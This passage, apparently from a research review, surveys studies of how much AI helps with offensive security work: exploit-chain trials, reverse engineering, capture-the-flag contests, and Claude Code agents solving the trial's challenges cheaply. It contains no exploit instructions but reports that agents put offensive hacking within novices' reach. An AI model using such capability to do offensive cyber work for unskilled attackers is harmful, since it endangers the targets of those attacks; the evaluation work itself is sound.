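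A single speed-up figure for reverse engineering would make an uplift estimate misleading if it combined these two effects. An exploit developer working on a browser engine with many custom parts might gain much less from AI than one working on a program built from familiar components, even if both would need the same number of hours without it.

AI did worst at pointing out vulnerabilities. Participants who more often asked the AI for vulnerabilities tended to score lower, although people who were already struggling may have asked more. In three cases the AI suggested a memory flaw that didn't exist, and the participant included it in the final explanation. These three people spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved.

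Basque and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when someone first looks at a function. Nine of the ten best performers with AI usually asked all their questions about a function on their first visit. However, the researchers randomised who had access to AI but not when they used it. Someone who understands a function immediately has no reason to return and ask more, so asking everything on the first visit could be a result of good understanding as well as a cause.

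The study is still some evidence that AI was weaker at deeper analysis, since participants were free to attempt it and experts gained little from AI. But the participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are older than most of those in RAND's trial. They also couldn't run the programs or use a debugger, and they didn't have to build a working exploit.

### The same challenges with newer agents

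After the trial, RAND gave its challenges to Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People in the trial had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

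The trial's small effects are therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps now. Almost everyone had failed on the harder chains, so a novice who can install Claude Code and give it simple instructions could go from almost no chance of success to a very good one. Sperisen and colleagues didn't test novices, but their instructions required so little skill that the inference is reasonable. One agent also used progress that another had left on a target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

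The follow-up doesn't show why people had failed with the earlier models, because RAND changed both the model and the way of using it. People in the trial had a chatbot and had to carry out its suggestions themselves, while Claude Code could run commands and react to the results. Two other studies help separate the effects of these changes.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people in a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. The contestants had an AI assistant that offered three Claude models, and the researchers also ran the same models as agents. The best agent would have finished second, at a cost of about $95. Opus 4.1, which was also in RAND's trial, would have finished fifth with the same agent software.

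The same models therefore did better as agents than most teams did with an assistant. Contestants often pasted in a whole challenge with a brief request to solve it, then gave the assistant too little information about what had happened since. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the comparison wasn't randomised, but the result still suggests that people in RAND's trial got less out of the models than they could have.

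The models have also improved. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the two programs from the reverse-engineering study, with identical tools and a seven-point version of the checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model from RAND's trial, averaged 2.2 points on one program and 3.2 on the other. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, while the ten best humans averaged 6.7 and 5.5.

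GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all came within a point of the best humans or beat them, and took about 11 minutes per program instead of 75 and 47 minutes. The programs' source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. If they didn't, the weakness at deeper analysis that the first study found was largely a limit of older models, at least for small programs.

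How these agents worked also helps explain why human hours can be a poor guide to what is hard for AI. On one program, 86% of the best humans' views of functions were repeat visits, compared with 8% for the strong agents. People presumably return because they can't keep the whole program in mind, while an agent can keep the code it has read in its context window, the text a model can use at one time. That advantage shrinks on large programs. For 39% of the Windows applications that Doria and colleagues examined, the reconstructed code was too long even for a window of a million tokens.

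RAND's harder chains were also much easier than a modern exploit. Opus 4.6 solved them all, but on ExploitGym it built no exploits with the defences turned on. Nearly everyone in the trial failed to solve the chains, but their results can't show whether AI would help people with a difficult mitigation bypass.

If a trial takes months to run and publish, people will often have stopped using the models it tested. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems. They describe two emerging solutions, standard libraries of tasks and test systems whose versions are recorded, which could let researchers repeat a trial with a new model and keep everything else the same.

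### Who gains most

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), an earlier study at Meta, also found larger gains for novices. Its participants were 31 offensive security experts and 31 technical employees from outside security. Each had an hour for a simulated attack without AI, then an hour for a similar one with Llama 3 405B. Because the AI session always came second, practice could explain some of the improvement, though time pressure in that session could also have reduced it. One expert said the model was good at judging possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try.

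Results from a contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) compares 120 teams with AI agents to 958 teams without them, and reports that the strongest teams gained most.

| Study | Who got AI | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Everyone, in the second hour | 22% more phases completed | 6% fewer phases completed |
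| Basque and colleagues | Everyone, on one program chosen at random | 98% higher score per minute | No significant change |
| Aguirre and colleagues | A random half | 18 points on the easiest chain | 5 points on the easiest chain |
| Mitchell | 120 teams, not chosen at random | Weaker results than without AI | Up to 4.1 times as many tasks |

The contest is weaker evidence about cause than the trials, because teams that used agents may have differed from the others in other ways. It also differed from the trials in ways that could reverse the pattern. It had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty, so strong teams had more room to improve than on an easy chain. An expert who runs agents can also recognise when one is going wrong, as the expert at Arizona State University did when an agent was stuck.

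Skill in using AI may matter separately from skill in security. In Tang and colleagues' contest, people with more experience of using AI on security problems succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. People new to using AI this way also received 91% of the refusals. Basque and colleagues found no benefit from such experience, perhaps because their participants mostly chose ready-made requests from a menu instead of writing their own.

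Professional exploit developers are largely missing from this evidence. The experts in Meta's study had one hour per attack, and those in Basque and colleagues' study, who averaged six years' experience, only read code. These studies therefore can't show whether AI saves a specialist the most time on primitives, mitigation bypass or reliability work.

A trial that could show this would be expensive, partly because exploits vary so much in how long they take to develop. A rough calculation suggests that, if times varied as much as they do in BUSBY's records, researchers would need about 40 specialists in each group, many working for weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of overall speed.
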